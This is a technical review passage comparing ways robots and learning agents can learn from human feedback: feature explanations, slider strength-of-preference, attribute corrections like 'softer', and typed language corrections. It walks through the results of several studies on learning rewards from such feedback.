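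The algorithm keeps a list of remembered animals, each with a set of features that a new animal must have to get the same label. Each mistake either adds a feature to one of these sets or adds an animal to the list. If the animals divide into m groups, and one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels, the list has at most m entries, each with at most m features. The algorithm therefore makes at most m² mistakes, no matter how many features exist. In a small test with 101 animals and 21 features, it made no more mistakes after the first 14.

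*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) found the most extreme gap between learning from labels alone and learning with feature feedback. Each item in its example is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and the digit at one unknown position determines the label. An adversary can make a learner that sees only labels fail in every round, forever. With feature feedback the learner makes at most one mistake, because the first correction names the position. The gap can be this large because the bit count, log2(2K), grows without limit as the number of features grows, so the example is weak evidence about a system with eight attributes.

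Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, compared several levels of detail in feedback. A learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, each with S options. Their measure of difficulty grows like S^L if the learner hears only whether the whole solution is right, like S × L if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and like L if the feedback also corrects that step. With five steps and ten options, the measure is 100,000, 50 and 5 respectively. If the ten options were ordered levels, a learner told "higher" or "lower" would find each one within four tries, or 20 in total. Attribute feedback would therefore fall between identifying an error and correcting it.

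The exponential gap depends on the reward giving no credit for partial success. A preference pair that favored the solution with more correct steps would narrow the gap considerably.

Detailed feedback can also make faulty answers more harmful. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that if a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, k faulty answers can raise that number to about (k + 1)d. With d = 10 and five faulty answers, the worst case is between 53 and 65 mistakes. The learner may remember an example with the wrong label and cite it repeatedly, which makes every later explanation about that example useless. With labels alone, faulty answers do not multiply the number of mistakes in this way.

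That is a worst case, which uses a technique from cryptography to make the explanations useless until the learner has collected d of them. For the simpler setting with m groups, *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) showed that learning still works with an imperfect teacher, and that the number of available features still does not matter. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) then reduced the harm from faulty answers, so that it grows linearly with their number instead of quadratically.

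In a review on the NeurIPS page for *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), an anonymous referee objected that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. The learner does build its rules from features the teacher supplies. Mistake counts leave out the teacher's effort, just as bit counts leave out the time it takes to answer.

### How much better and how much more

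A preference pair also leaves out how strongly the person prefers the winner. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the choice between two robot trajectories with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

Their analysis uses the weights picture. Suppose the first walk is 2 units softer than the second and 1 unit slower. If the person chooses the first walk, then 2 × (weight on softness) − (weight on speed) is at least zero, which rules out half of the possible weights. A slider position between the ends gives the exact value of that expression, relative to the value at which the person would push the slider all the way. The possible weights then lie on a line instead of filling half a plane. Wilde and colleagues proved that, without noise, the worst-case error from slider answers is never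 higher than from choices on the same pairs.

Noise removes much of this precision. The slider in the user studies had 21 positions, so one answer could carry at most 4.4 bits. The typical error, estimated from pilot trials, was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people's true positions were spread evenly along the slider, errors of that size would leave less than 1 bit. The slider still did better than a three-way choice that included "about equal", because the same noise affects the choice. In two studies with 32 participants in total, what the robot learned from sliders predicted people's later answers better. But participants did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice slightly easier.

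Two papers from 2025 argue that a learner needs to know how strongly one answer is preferred to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that fixes a dangerous medical error and another that makes small improvements to two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far more valuable. Their proof uses two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. The developers produce identical preference data, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is the wrong one for at least one of them.

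Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model can't always recover strength of preference from how often people choose each output, as is often claimed, because people would reject an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice almost equally often, near 100% of the time. Most data sets also contain only one judgment per pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

Labelers were asked how much they would pay for the better answer, which they said took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In a test with 401 cases, where the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts favored the labeler's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The information missing from choices therefore matters in practice, but choices were usually enough.

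Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, proved that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could be. The shortfall can grow with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. The model typically passes over a strategy that works fairly well everywhere but is rarely the best for a particular prompt, because that strategy keeps losing comparisons. They agree that inconsistent choices can reveal how strong a preference is, but only if the learner knows the rule that connects inconsistency to strength, and some plausible rules do not reveal enough. A small amount of graded data removes most of the shortfall.

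Attribute feedback does not automatically fill this gap. Whitfill and Slocum's two developers could also agree that one answer should be "more accurate" and another "better spelled", and still disagree about which matters more. Adding a degree doesn't settle the disagreement, because "much softer" gives the size of a change rather than its importance, as "much better" would. A patient may want a much friendlier letter and a slightly lower dose, and care far more about the dose. The relative importance of the attributes stops mattering only if the system can reach the target on all of them at once.

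Including a degree in each answer makes the search faster. In the example with 64 combinations, "slightly softer", "softer" and "much softer" could stand for one level, two levels, and three or more. Two answers per attribute would then be enough, or four in total instead of six, provided that the system's definition of "much" matches the owner's.

### Where the counts stop applying

Xu and colleagues' guarantees assume that the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one, that the learner can interpret the feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased. For attribute feedback, the first assumption fails when the named attributes do not cover what the person cares about. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size. Answers about those features would never reveal that preference, however many the person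 gave.

A map can also be only roughly right. Jamieson and Nowak tested their method on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional map, the method needed 14.5% of the possible comparisons, but its rankings contradicted 31% of the judgments. The map alone contradicted 23%, so most of the error would have remained no matter how many comparisons the method used.

The second assumption fails when people and systems understand words differently. Yang and colleagues trained a model to match phrases such as "move higher" to differences between trajectories. On new examples, it got the direction right 83% of the time in one simulated environment and 85% in the other. If the errors were random, a 1-bit direction would carry 0.34 to 0.39 bits after passing through this model. Consistent misunderstandings are worse than random errors. If an owner always says "softer" to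 mean "slower", the noise formula doesn't apply, because the learner becomes more and more confident about the wrong attribute.

The searches above all assume that the system can change one attribute without changing the others. Suppose each unit of change in softness shifts speed by half a unit, and vice versa. Correcting a softness error of 1 puts speed off by 0.5, and correcting speed then puts softness off by 0.25. The error shrinks, but correcting it takes extra rounds. If each change shifted the other attribute by a full unit, the error would never shrink. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where a robot that responded only to the latest remark could get stuck in a loop of good but not optimal trajectories. A system that remembers earlier remarks can avoid the loop, because those remarks still contain valid information about the target, but it can't match the target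 if none of the behaviors it can produce has that combination of attributes.

Comparisons have the same problem at the learning stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that pairwise data can identify only the combinations of weights that affect the difference in reward between the outputs people compare. The robot's owner could separate softness from speed by judging a pair in which the softer walk is not also slower, but a robot that cannot change the two separately never produces such a pair.

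## Experiments with simulated teachers

Guan and colleagues tested attribute feedback with a simulated teacher, a program that is given the target behavior, measures what the agent does, and answers "softer" or "smaller steps" accordingly. When their main system succeeded, it needed an average of 2.5 to 6.4 answers, depending on the task. A system that learned from preference pairs needed 85 to 162 on three tasks and almost always failed on the fourth. Much of that gap may come from the information each system had before the first answer.

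### RBA-Global and RBA-Local

Guan and colleagues built two systems, both named after relative behavioral attributes (RBA). In each, the engineers who build the agent first label clips of behavior, and users make requests later.

RBA-Global starts with an estimator that learns to score clips on each attribute from pairs that the engineers have put in order. It scores every state in a clip and adds up the results. Write ζ(A) for clip A's total on softness. Training fits the totals to the engineers' orderings with

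P(A is softer than B) = exp(ζ(A)) / (exp(ζ(A)) + exp(ζ(B)))

Each total ranges from −20 to 20. A clip's totals on all the attributes form a vector v(A), such as (10, −4) for softness and step size.

The second part is a reward function, r(s | t), which takes a target vector t as an input along with the state s. It learns from artificial preferences. For a given target, clip A beats clip B if it is closer by more than a small margin ξ:

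|v(A) − t| < |v(B) − t| − ξ

If the target is (11, −5), a clip at (10, −4) is 1.4 away and a clip at (4, −5) is 7 away, so the first is preferred. The researchers train the reward function to give the closer clip a higher total reward, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as ordinary preference learning. They create each example by drawing three clips at random and treating one as the target, so this stage needs no further labels from people. They could instead have rewarded the agent directly at the end of each attempt for landing near the target, but a reward that arrives only at the end is usually hard to learn from.

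A user's request changes only t. The system uses binary search to find the right value for each attribute, with the lowest and highest scores in the data as the starting bounds.

Suppose both scores run from −16 to 16, and the owner of the household robot would be happy with anything within 2 points of softness 11 and step size −5:

| Clip | Target (softness, step size) | Owner's answer | Softness range left | Step size range left |
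|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | "softer, smaller steps" | 0 to 16 | −16 to 0 |
| 2 | (8, −8) | "softer, larger steps" | 8 to 16 | −8 to 0 |
| 3 | (12, −4) | accepts | | |

The owner never sees the numbers. Between clips, the agent has to find a way of walking that earns a high reward for the new target.

RBA-Local has no scores and no target. Its reward function takes the clip that the user has just seen (C), the attribute (α) and the requested direction (h), and it favors clips that differ from C by a small but noticeable amount on that attribute and as little as possible on the others. The engineers train it on pairs in which clip T is a good small edit of clip C. Write R(T) for the total of r(s | α, h, C) over the states in T. For any other clip N from the data, training raises

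P(T preferred to N) = exp(R(T)) / (exp(R(T)) + exp(R(N)))

N is a random clip, so it will usually change too much, too little or the wrong thing.

In RBA-Local, the owner who says "softer" gets a slightly softer walk and has to repeat it for each further step, so the search is slower than halving a range. The training pairs are also harder to collect, because someone has to find clips that differ by one small step, and people can disagree about how small that is. But the reward function handles one attribute at a time, so engineers can keep adding attributes, whereas RBA-Global's target vector has a fixed length.

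### The results

The four tasks were a two-legged walker (step size and softness), a robot arm that lifts objects (speed and unsteadiness), a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind) and a crawling snake (width of its bends, compression and speed). For each task, the researchers drew 20 targets that did not appear in the training data. A trial succeeded if the behavior came within a set tolerance of the target after at most 500 answers. The tolerance divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels.

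The baseline system learned a reward from preference pairs, following the method of Christiano and colleagues. Guan and colleagues strengthened it by having it sample many behaviors from the policies that had produced the training data and show the one with the highest predicted reward, instead of training an agent after every answer. They also tried several ways of choosing the pairs and reported the best results.

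Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of answers in successful trials. In the rows marked "words", the system received a language model's encoding of each attribute's description instead of the attribute's position in a list.

| Method | Lane change | Robot arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95%, 4.0 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.2 | 100%, 3.8 |
| RBA-Global, words | 100%, 3.1 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.4 | 95%, 3.8 |
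| RBA-Local | 70%, 7.1 | 70%, 12.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 95%, 5.5 |
| RBA-Local, words | 90%, 5.8 | 80%, 10.8 | 60%, 4.2 | 90%, 5.2 |
| Preference pairs | 100%, 162 | 60%, 160 | 5%, not given | 100%, 85 |

With 20 targets per task, each trial accounts for 5% of the success rate, so small differences between the RBA rows mean little. RBA-Global needed 23 to 57 times fewer answers than the preference learner on the three tasks where the preference learner had an average, a difference too large to be luck. But the preference learner matched or beat every version of RBA on success rate for lane changing and walking.

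Guan and colleagues then made the tolerance five to ten times tighter. RBA-Global's success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, with averages of 6.8 to 8.0 answers. The version with words did about as well on three tasks but fell to 25% on the snake. The two versions of RBA-Local succeeded in 25% to 50% of trials, and the preference learner in 5% to 35%. The preference learner's average for the robot arm was 81 answers, half what it had needed with the looser tolerance. That average counts only the three trials out of 20 that succeeded, so the lower figure does not reflect faster learning.

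### Where the gap comes from

The preference learner had good behaviors to choose from but no scale for softness or step size, so it had to infer from the answers alone what made one clip better than another. RBA-Global already had two or three such scales and only had to find a point on each.

A rough calculation suggests that the scales matter more than the words. Five to ten levels on each of two attributes make 25 to 100 combinations. Because the simulated teacher makes no mistakes, a learner that knew the scales and chose its pairs well could in principle find the right combination with five to seven comparisons. RBA-Global needed about three or four answers on the two-attribute tasks, and each answer could cover both attributes. By this estimate, the words roughly halve the number of answers needed, and the lack of scales accounts for the rest of the gap, from seven comparisons or fewer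 up to 85 or more. Guan and colleagues did not test a preference learner that had their attribute scores, and nobody seems to have done so since.

The targets also favored RBA. Each was a combination of levels on the attributes that the system had been trained on, so the simulated teacher could always ask for the change it needed. An owner who wanted the robot to swing its arms less could not have asked for that, because arm swing was not one of the attributes, while a preference learner could have learned it from enough comparisons.

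The simulated teacher was also ideal in that its definition of "softer" matched the engineers'. The researchers measured softness by the speed of the robot's feet, including how fast they landed, and used this measure both to create the training data and to answer as the user. A user in a real household might mean something different by "softer".

RBA also needs labels before anyone can use it. To learn two attributes, RBA-Global needed around 200 labeled clips and their orderings, and RBA-Local needed around 200 pairs. Guan and colleagues point out that this work is spread across later users, but the number of users needed to break even depends on how much work the ordering takes. If each clip counts as one answer, the system breaks even by the second or third user. If someone has to sort all 200 clips on both attributes by comparing pairs, that takes about 2,500 comparisons, and the system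 breaks even after 16 to 31 users. A company selling thousands of robots could easily justify either amount of work, but a laboratory adjusting one robot for one person might not. The researchers also tried to discover attributes without labels, using a method for finding patterns of variation in the clips. It grouped similar clips together but did not put them in any meaningful order.

### Corrections without a prepared scale

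Some corrections, such as "more to the left", need no labeling in advance because a robot can already measure the relevant quantity, in this case its heading. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained agents on such corrections in *CueLearner*. Each correction applies to a single action instead of a whole trajectory, and gives the direction of the change but not its size.

In their definition, the ideal feedback on action a in state s is the direction in which a small change to a would most increase the reward that the agent can expect, or zero if the action is already the best one. A neural network φ learns to predict this feedback, scaled to a small step. The agent can then correct itself without asking again, by repeating

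new action = old action + φ(state, old action)

until the changes become negligible or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The researchers tested this on simulated billiards, where the action is the direction of the shot, and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Programs again provided the feedback. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training needed by about a third. Marking actions good or bad took five times as many labels for the same speedup. In the navigation task, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, while good-or-bad marks took almost ten times as many. Demonstrations of the right action did no better than corrections did in billiards, but in navigation they needed only 50 to 100 labels.

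Nobody had labeled any clips beforehand in this comparison, so the label counts include all of the teaching. However, the good/bad labels were a weak baseline. In billiards, a shot counted as good if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. About 3% of random shots meet this standard, so a "bad" label provides very little information. A good/bad label on a random shot carries about 0.18 bits on average, while "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" carries about 1 bit, which would explain the factor of five. For navigation, where the margin was 20 degrees, the same calculation gives a factor of only two, so something else must have contributed. Schiavi and colleagues did not test preference pairs.

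They also gave 500 corrections themselves, using a three-option menu, in under 40 minutes. Each correction took less than five seconds on average, about as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took to compare two clips. The robot trained on those corrections walked through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

The method can also adjust an agent that has already been trained. After about 500 corrections, the robot passed obstacles on the preferred side 96% of the time and reached the goal no less often than before. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. The method did not help with larger changes. In a new building with narrow corridors and doorways, the robot succeeded 68% of the time without corrections and 61% with them, when the learned model could turn it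 in any direction. The program acting as teacher reached 93% under the same conditions, so the corrections were good but the model had failed to learn them.

### Failures at the extremes

RBA-Global and RBA-Local both failed more often when the target was near the end of a scale, such as a very soft or a very reckless walk. In one trial, RBA-Global raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer and the binary search got stuck. On the lane-change task, it could not increase the distance to the car behind when the steering was very gentle. RBA-Local sometimes returned the clip it had started from, as it did when a robot taking very long steps was asked to walk more softly.

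Guan and colleagues traced RBA-Global's failures to the reward function. The estimator's scores still tracked the true attribute levels at both ends of the scale. Scoring clips is easier because it requires only one ordering of clips per attribute, while the reward function has to learn a different ordering for every possible target.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, kept the attribute scores but replaced the reward function. They objected that it judges behavior one step at a time, although an attribute such as stride belongs to a whole movement, and that the agent needs more training whenever the user wants something different. Their system uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise, in a series of small steps, into a plan for the robot's next movements. The model's inputs are the requested level of each attribute, from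 0 to 1, and a list of the attributes the user cares about, so a new request requires changing only these inputs. The model generates several plans, the attribute model scores them, and the robot takes the first step of the plan closest to the request before planning again.

The researchers compared AlignDiff with three other ways of using the same attribute scores, including an improved version of RBA's reward function. The main test used simulated robots with one or two legs. The researchers made three videos of a robot, with an attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and asked people to put the shuffled videos in order. Guessing would succeed about one time in six. In all, 424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires. When crowd workers had supplied the training labels, people sorted AlignDiff's videos correctly 85% of the time and those of the RBA-style system 25% of the time. The 25% average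 includes two robots that the RBA-style system hardly learned to control. On the two-legged walker, where that system worked best, people sorted its videos correctly 59% of the time, compared with 94% for AlignDiff.

This is good evidence that AlignDiff's levels look different to people, at least when they are far apart. It does not show how many requests a user would need, because the researchers gave the system target numbers directly. AlignDiff also used more training labels than Guan and colleagues' study, with 4,000 per robot from a pool of 100 workers. Fewer might have been enough, since in a test on the one-legged robot with labels from a program, cutting the number from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the matching score by only 1%, though cutting it to 500 lowered it by 16%.

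### Labels from programs and labels from people

Dong and colleagues trained every system twice, once on labels from crowd workers and once on labels that a program computed from quantities such as the robot's speed. AlignDiff did better with the program's labels (0.525 against 0.465) on the automatic measure, which uses the system's own attribute model to check whether the robot hit its target. When people sorted the videos, however, it did better with human labels (85% against 74%).

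The automatic measure checks whether the system is consistent with itself, and labels from a program are easier to match because they contain no noise. The crowd workers may also have been labeling something slightly different from what a program measures. For the walker's stride, they were instructed to mark a clip as weaker if the robot was falling or shaking, so a robot that flung its legs apart as it fell would not count as having a long stride. A program that measures only the distance between the feet would give it a high score. Guan and colleagues used a program for both the labels and the final judgment, so their experiment could not have detected this kind of problem.

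Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, argued in general against relying on simulated teachers, citing earlier work in which synthetic and human labels often disagreed. They built a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, including judgments of which clip shows more of each attribute. In three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on crowd workers' labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on a program's labels. About three quarters of the difference came from one task, a left turn across traffic, where the rates were 70% and 52%. These results are suggestive at best, because there were three training runs per task. But *Uni-RLHF* also describes the driving learned from human feedback as more cautious and more compliant with the rules.

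### "Less aggressive" driving

People are most likely to ask a machine to be less aggressive when it is driving, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure aggressiveness. *Control-ITRA* (2025), which describes a traffic simulation model, calls the definition an open question because aggressiveness can mean hard acceleration, sharp turns or following too closely. The model uses target speed as a stand-in. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) rewards high acceleration and fast turning. *STAGE* (2026) learns a continuous style value from pairs of driving clips, much as RBA-Global does, and its scoring rule for aggressiveness gives higher scores for greater speed and throttle use. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) uses a setting for the distance a racing car keeps from its opponents, up to 2 meters lengthwise and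 1 meter sideways, and smaller distances produce bolder overtaking.

If a passenger frightened by tailgating said "less aggressive", the first of these systems would slow the car, and the last would widen the gap to the car ahead. Each system could follow its own definition of "aggressive" perfectly, and it would then succeed in a test with a simulated teacher that used the same definition.

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) based its definition of aggressiveness on drivers' descriptions of themselves. Thirty people drove in a simulator and answered a questionnaire about aggressive driving. From this data, a network learned to represent each person's style with three numbers and to predict their questionnaire score from those numbers. To make the car more or less aggressive than its owner, the system moves the three numbers in the direction that changes the predicted score fastest,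 far enough to shift it by 15 points. In tests with 24 more people, this produced driving that was measurably more aggressive or more cautious. The researchers wanted other habits, including the minimum distance to the car ahead, to stay the same. A change in following distance would therefore be a side effect in *MAVERIC*, whereas the aggressiveness setting in the racing study controls distance to other cars directly.

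Prompting alone had little effect on the driving style of the model tested in *PersonaDrive* (2026). Changing the prompt from "conservative" to "aggressive" raised the car's average speed by only 6.2%, and acceleration followed no clear order across the styles. PersonaDrive got clearer differences by looking up examples of human driving in a separate database for each style. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses a language model to translate the style into reward weights for each traffic situation, then trains the driving model with those weights. Both systems offer three styles, so a passenger could ask for the next less aggressive style but not for a small adjustment.

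More aggressive driving also has effects that the person asking for it may not want. In the racing experiments of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), agents trained with an aggressive reward overtook more and finished higher than agents trained with a timid one, but they had more collisions and spent far more time off the track.

Passengers can guide a car's driving style one property at a time without having to define aggressiveness. In *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles using g-g plots*, Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019) had three people ride in a motion simulator and answer questions such as "Did you like the braking?" A "yes" raised the limit on how hard the car could brake, and a "no" lowered it. When an answer reversed the previous one, the system had found a bound, and it took smaller steps as the bounds closed in. The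 method is similar to RBA-Global's search but used real passengers, and it settled on a driving style for them. Because a "yes" always allowed more vigorous driving, the system searched for the most vigorous ride a passenger would accept, which may not be the one they would like best.

Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Driving Agent*, let passengers decide what to mention. In early trials, people could not get the ride they wanted by setting ten technical parameters, even though they understood what each one did. The researchers replaced these with eight requests that people used naturally, such as "less speed", "more gap" and "more comfort", none of which specified an amount. Thirty people then took four simulated taxi rides of about five minutes each, and made an average of 21 requests. After each request, an experimenter paused the ride, asked what the person meant,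 and adjusted the car until the person was satisfied.

Even with a human interpreter, that is several times as many answers as RBA-Global needed, partly because the car returned to a preset style halfway through and partly because passengers' wishes depended on the traffic. About a quarter of the requests came within seven seconds of a planned event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Guan and colleagues' simulated teacher, by contrast, had one fixed target per trial, and the trial ended when the agent reached it.

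Goldman and colleagues reduced the number of requests in two further experiments with new participants. The average fell to 12 when people could first choose among three driving styles derived from the earlier rides, and to 7 when the car also predicted discomfort and made the change that earlier passengers had asked for in similar situations. The car made about 20 such changes per person, and people overruled about four of them.

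## Experiments with human teachers

A simulated teacher always notices what is wrong and shares the engineers' definition of every attribute, but a person may do neither. Yang and colleagues tested attribute feedback with ten people, who watched a robot arm try to pick up a spoon hanging above a stove and then typed a correction such as "move farther from the stove". Participants rated this method 23.9% higher than choosing between two attempts, and they took 11.3% less time to give each answer.

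### Turning a sentence into preferences

Before the robot can learn from "farther from the stove", it must link the phrase to its own movements. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of trajectories and matched each pair with a sentence describing how the second trajectory differed from the first. The sentences describe differences, not preferences, so "move faster" fits any pair in which the second trajectory is faster, even if everyone would prefer the slower one.

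Two networks then learn to put trajectories and sentences in a shared space. One turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. The other, a pretrained language model, turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. If a sentence describes the change from trajectory A to trajectory B, training minimizes

−log σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the sentence points the same way as the change. It helped to adjust the language model during this training as well. When Yang and colleagues left it unchanged, the networks got the direction right about nine percentage points less often in each of two simulated environments.

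The system interprets a correction by adding ψ to the φ of the trajectory the person has just watched. The sum represents an imagined, improved trajectory, which the arm may not be able to perform. For example, in a simplified space with only two numbers, distance from the stove and speed, the original trajectory might be at (0.2, 0.4) and "farther from the stove" might be (1, 0). The improved trajectory would then be at (1.2, 0.4).

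The sentence implies that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the one they saw. Yang and colleagues call this the explicit preference and train the reward model on it with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two numbers, this preference shows the weight on distance is positive, which rules out half the possible weights.

The person could have said "faster" or "slower" but didn't, so the change they asked for probably matters more to them than either of those. This is the implicit preference. The system takes other sentences from its collection, works out where each would have led, and trains the reward model to score the requested change above the alternatives. In the example, (1.2, 0.4) should score higher than both (0.2, 1.4) and (0.2, −0.6). The weight on distance must then be larger than the absolute value of the weight on speed, which leaves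 only a quarter of the possible weights.

*Implied Feedback* (Parikh and Grauman, 2013) had used a similar idea in image search. It argued that users choose which image to comment on partly by comparing it with the others on the screen, so the choice carries information.

The implicit preference can mislead the learner if the person left out speed only because it was already right, or mentioned the stove because that was easier to put into words. The method also makes little use of how large a change the person asks for, because training pushes all sentence vectors toward the same length in the shared space. "Slightly farther" and "much farther" would therefore move the imagined trajectory by about the same amount.

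Yang and colleagues first tried the method with simulated people on two tasks, lifting a cube and pressing a button. The reward model needed fewer answers to learn to predict the simulated person's preferences when the answers were sentences than when they were comparisons. Removing either the explicit or the implicit part made it do worse. The comparison learner apparently used the same trajectory embeddings, so it could also draw on what the networks had learned about speed and distance. This was a fairer test than Guan and colleagues' experiment, in which only one method had the scales, but the comparison learner had to work with random pairs.

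### Ten people and a spoon

For the experiment with people, the networks learned from 321 recorded attempts by a real arm and from 496 sentences, most of them variations written by a language model. The ten participants then gave 20 typed corrections and made 20 choices between pairs. Half started with corrections and half with choices. After every five answers, they rated the attempt that the reward model considered best.

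The 23.9% figure is an average over survey questions about the experience of teaching, such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much participants trusted it. The ratings of the robot's behavior are better evidence about whether it learned what people wanted. These were also higher with sentences, as measured by the area under the ratings curve (p < 0.05 in a one-sample t-test). But ratings in the sentence condition fell between the fifth and tenth answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop could be noise from the small sample, or that people were more lenient early on, when they had watched only five attempts.

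Nine of the ten participants found sentences time-efficient, but only one said the same of comparisons. Eight were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons, and six with that of sentences. Participants watched one attempt to write a sentence and two to make a comparison, yet sentences saved only 11.3% of the time. This suggests that thinking of a sentence and typing it took up much of the time saved on watching. The time per answer also varied more with sentences.

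The task gave people few chances to name an attribute that the training sentences didn't cover. The written instructions told them that the robot should pick up the spoon and avoid the pan on the stove, and that speed was a matter of preference. The training sentences covered the same three attributes. The study shows that people can express these wishes in their own words and that the system can use them, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone disliked another attribute, such as how the arm twisted its wrist.

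In another test, the same participants corrected one poor attempt until they were satisfied or had made ten corrections. The number of corrections had two peaks, with some people needing only a few and others many. The robot could choose only from 32 recorded attempts, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some participants wanted one that wasn't among them.

### Choosing what to show

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method so that the system picks which attempt to show. It looks for the attempt with the highest value of

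H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences)

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is large when the system can't predict what the person will say. The second is large when even someone with known preferences could give several different answers. Suppose the system already knows how far from the pan the arm should stay but not how fast it should move. An attempt at the right distance and medium speed is then a good one to show, because the person will probably say "faster" or "slower". An attempt that is slightly wrong in every way is a poor choice, because the person could complain about anything.

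In simulation, the reward model learned fastest from chosen attempts, slower from random ones, and slowest from comparisons. As it received more answers, the comparison learner got better at predicting preferences between typical trajectories but worse at picking the best trajectory.

Ten people then taught the real arm, giving 20 corrections on attempts the system chose and 20 on attempts chosen at random. Average survey scores were 8.31% higher when the system chose, but the difference in how people rated the learned behavior was not statistically significant. With 20 corrections and only 32 recorded attempts, random selection would have shown people many of the same attempts as the system did.

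Hirota and colleagues didn't let the comparison learner choose its pairs, so their results can't show whether corrections beat well-chosen comparisons.

### Asking why one option won

The driving study by Basu and colleagues comes closer to that test. Both of its learners had the same seven driving features and selected their own questions. The main difference was that people also told one learner which feature was most responsible for their choice.

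Ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each kind. They then saw how each learner's car would drive in ten new situations, and chose the car that had learned from named features 74% of the time. They also rated it as closer to what they wanted (F(1,175) = 11.52, p < 0.001) and were more willing to ride in it (F(1,175) = 14.41, p < 0.001). This is good evidence that naming a feature makes a comparison more useful, at least when the feature list is short and clear. However, each named-feature question required two answers, and the study compared the methods by number of questions, not by time. The other learner might have caught up if the students had spent the extra effort on more comparisons.

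In a pilot, people were also better at the comparisons when they had to name a feature. Basu and colleagues fitted a model of how reliably people picked the drive that suited their own preferences, and estimated that a person would pick a drive that was better by half a unit of reward 94% of the time with the feature question and 69% without it. Participants in the main study agreed that the feature questions helped them compare, rating this 6.3 out of 7 on average. But the learner that asked for features chose different pairs from the other learner, favoring ones that differed in only a few ways, which may be easier to judge.

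People don't always know their reasons, so Basu and colleagues also simulated people who could skip the feature question when several features mattered about equally. For one set of true preferences, skipping raised the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. Surprisingly, that probability fell to 0.23 if the learner accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions.

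### Treating silence as an answer

Peng and colleagues' swapping method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. This is a stronger assumption than the one in Yang and colleagues' system, which is that an unmentioned change would have helped less. Suppose two mushrooms differ in texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell, and a person mentions only color. Each of the other five features can be swapped or left alone, which gives 32 versions of the pair. One explained choice therefore yields 31 new examples in addition to the original.

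Thirty-six people recruited online took part, in three groups of 12. Everyone judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. The first group only chose the better mushroom in each pair. The second group also chose which mushroom was better on each feature, such as color. The third group did all of this and also described in words which features mattered.

The reward model trained on the last group's answers was the most accurate, measured by the probability it gave to the best mushroom, and it needed fewer pairs to reach that accuracy. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. This is expected from the method, because people leave more features unmentioned in that case and each answer yields more new examples.

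Participants learned to read a scoring rule, which gave the value of a certain color, for example, and answered according to that rule rather than their own tastes. This let Peng and colleagues check the results against a known truth, but it also removed the hardest part of the job, because the rule showed participants which features mattered. Someone choosing a mushroom for dinner may give a reason that had little to do with the choice, or forget one that did, and each such mistake would be copied into many new examples.

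The same method worked with less tidy language. Peng and colleagues took descriptions that people had written for a flight-booking task, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", and had GPT-4 list the features each one mentioned. Across 20 sets of preferences, the reward model again needed fewer examples than when it learned from choices alone. These preferences had also been assigned.

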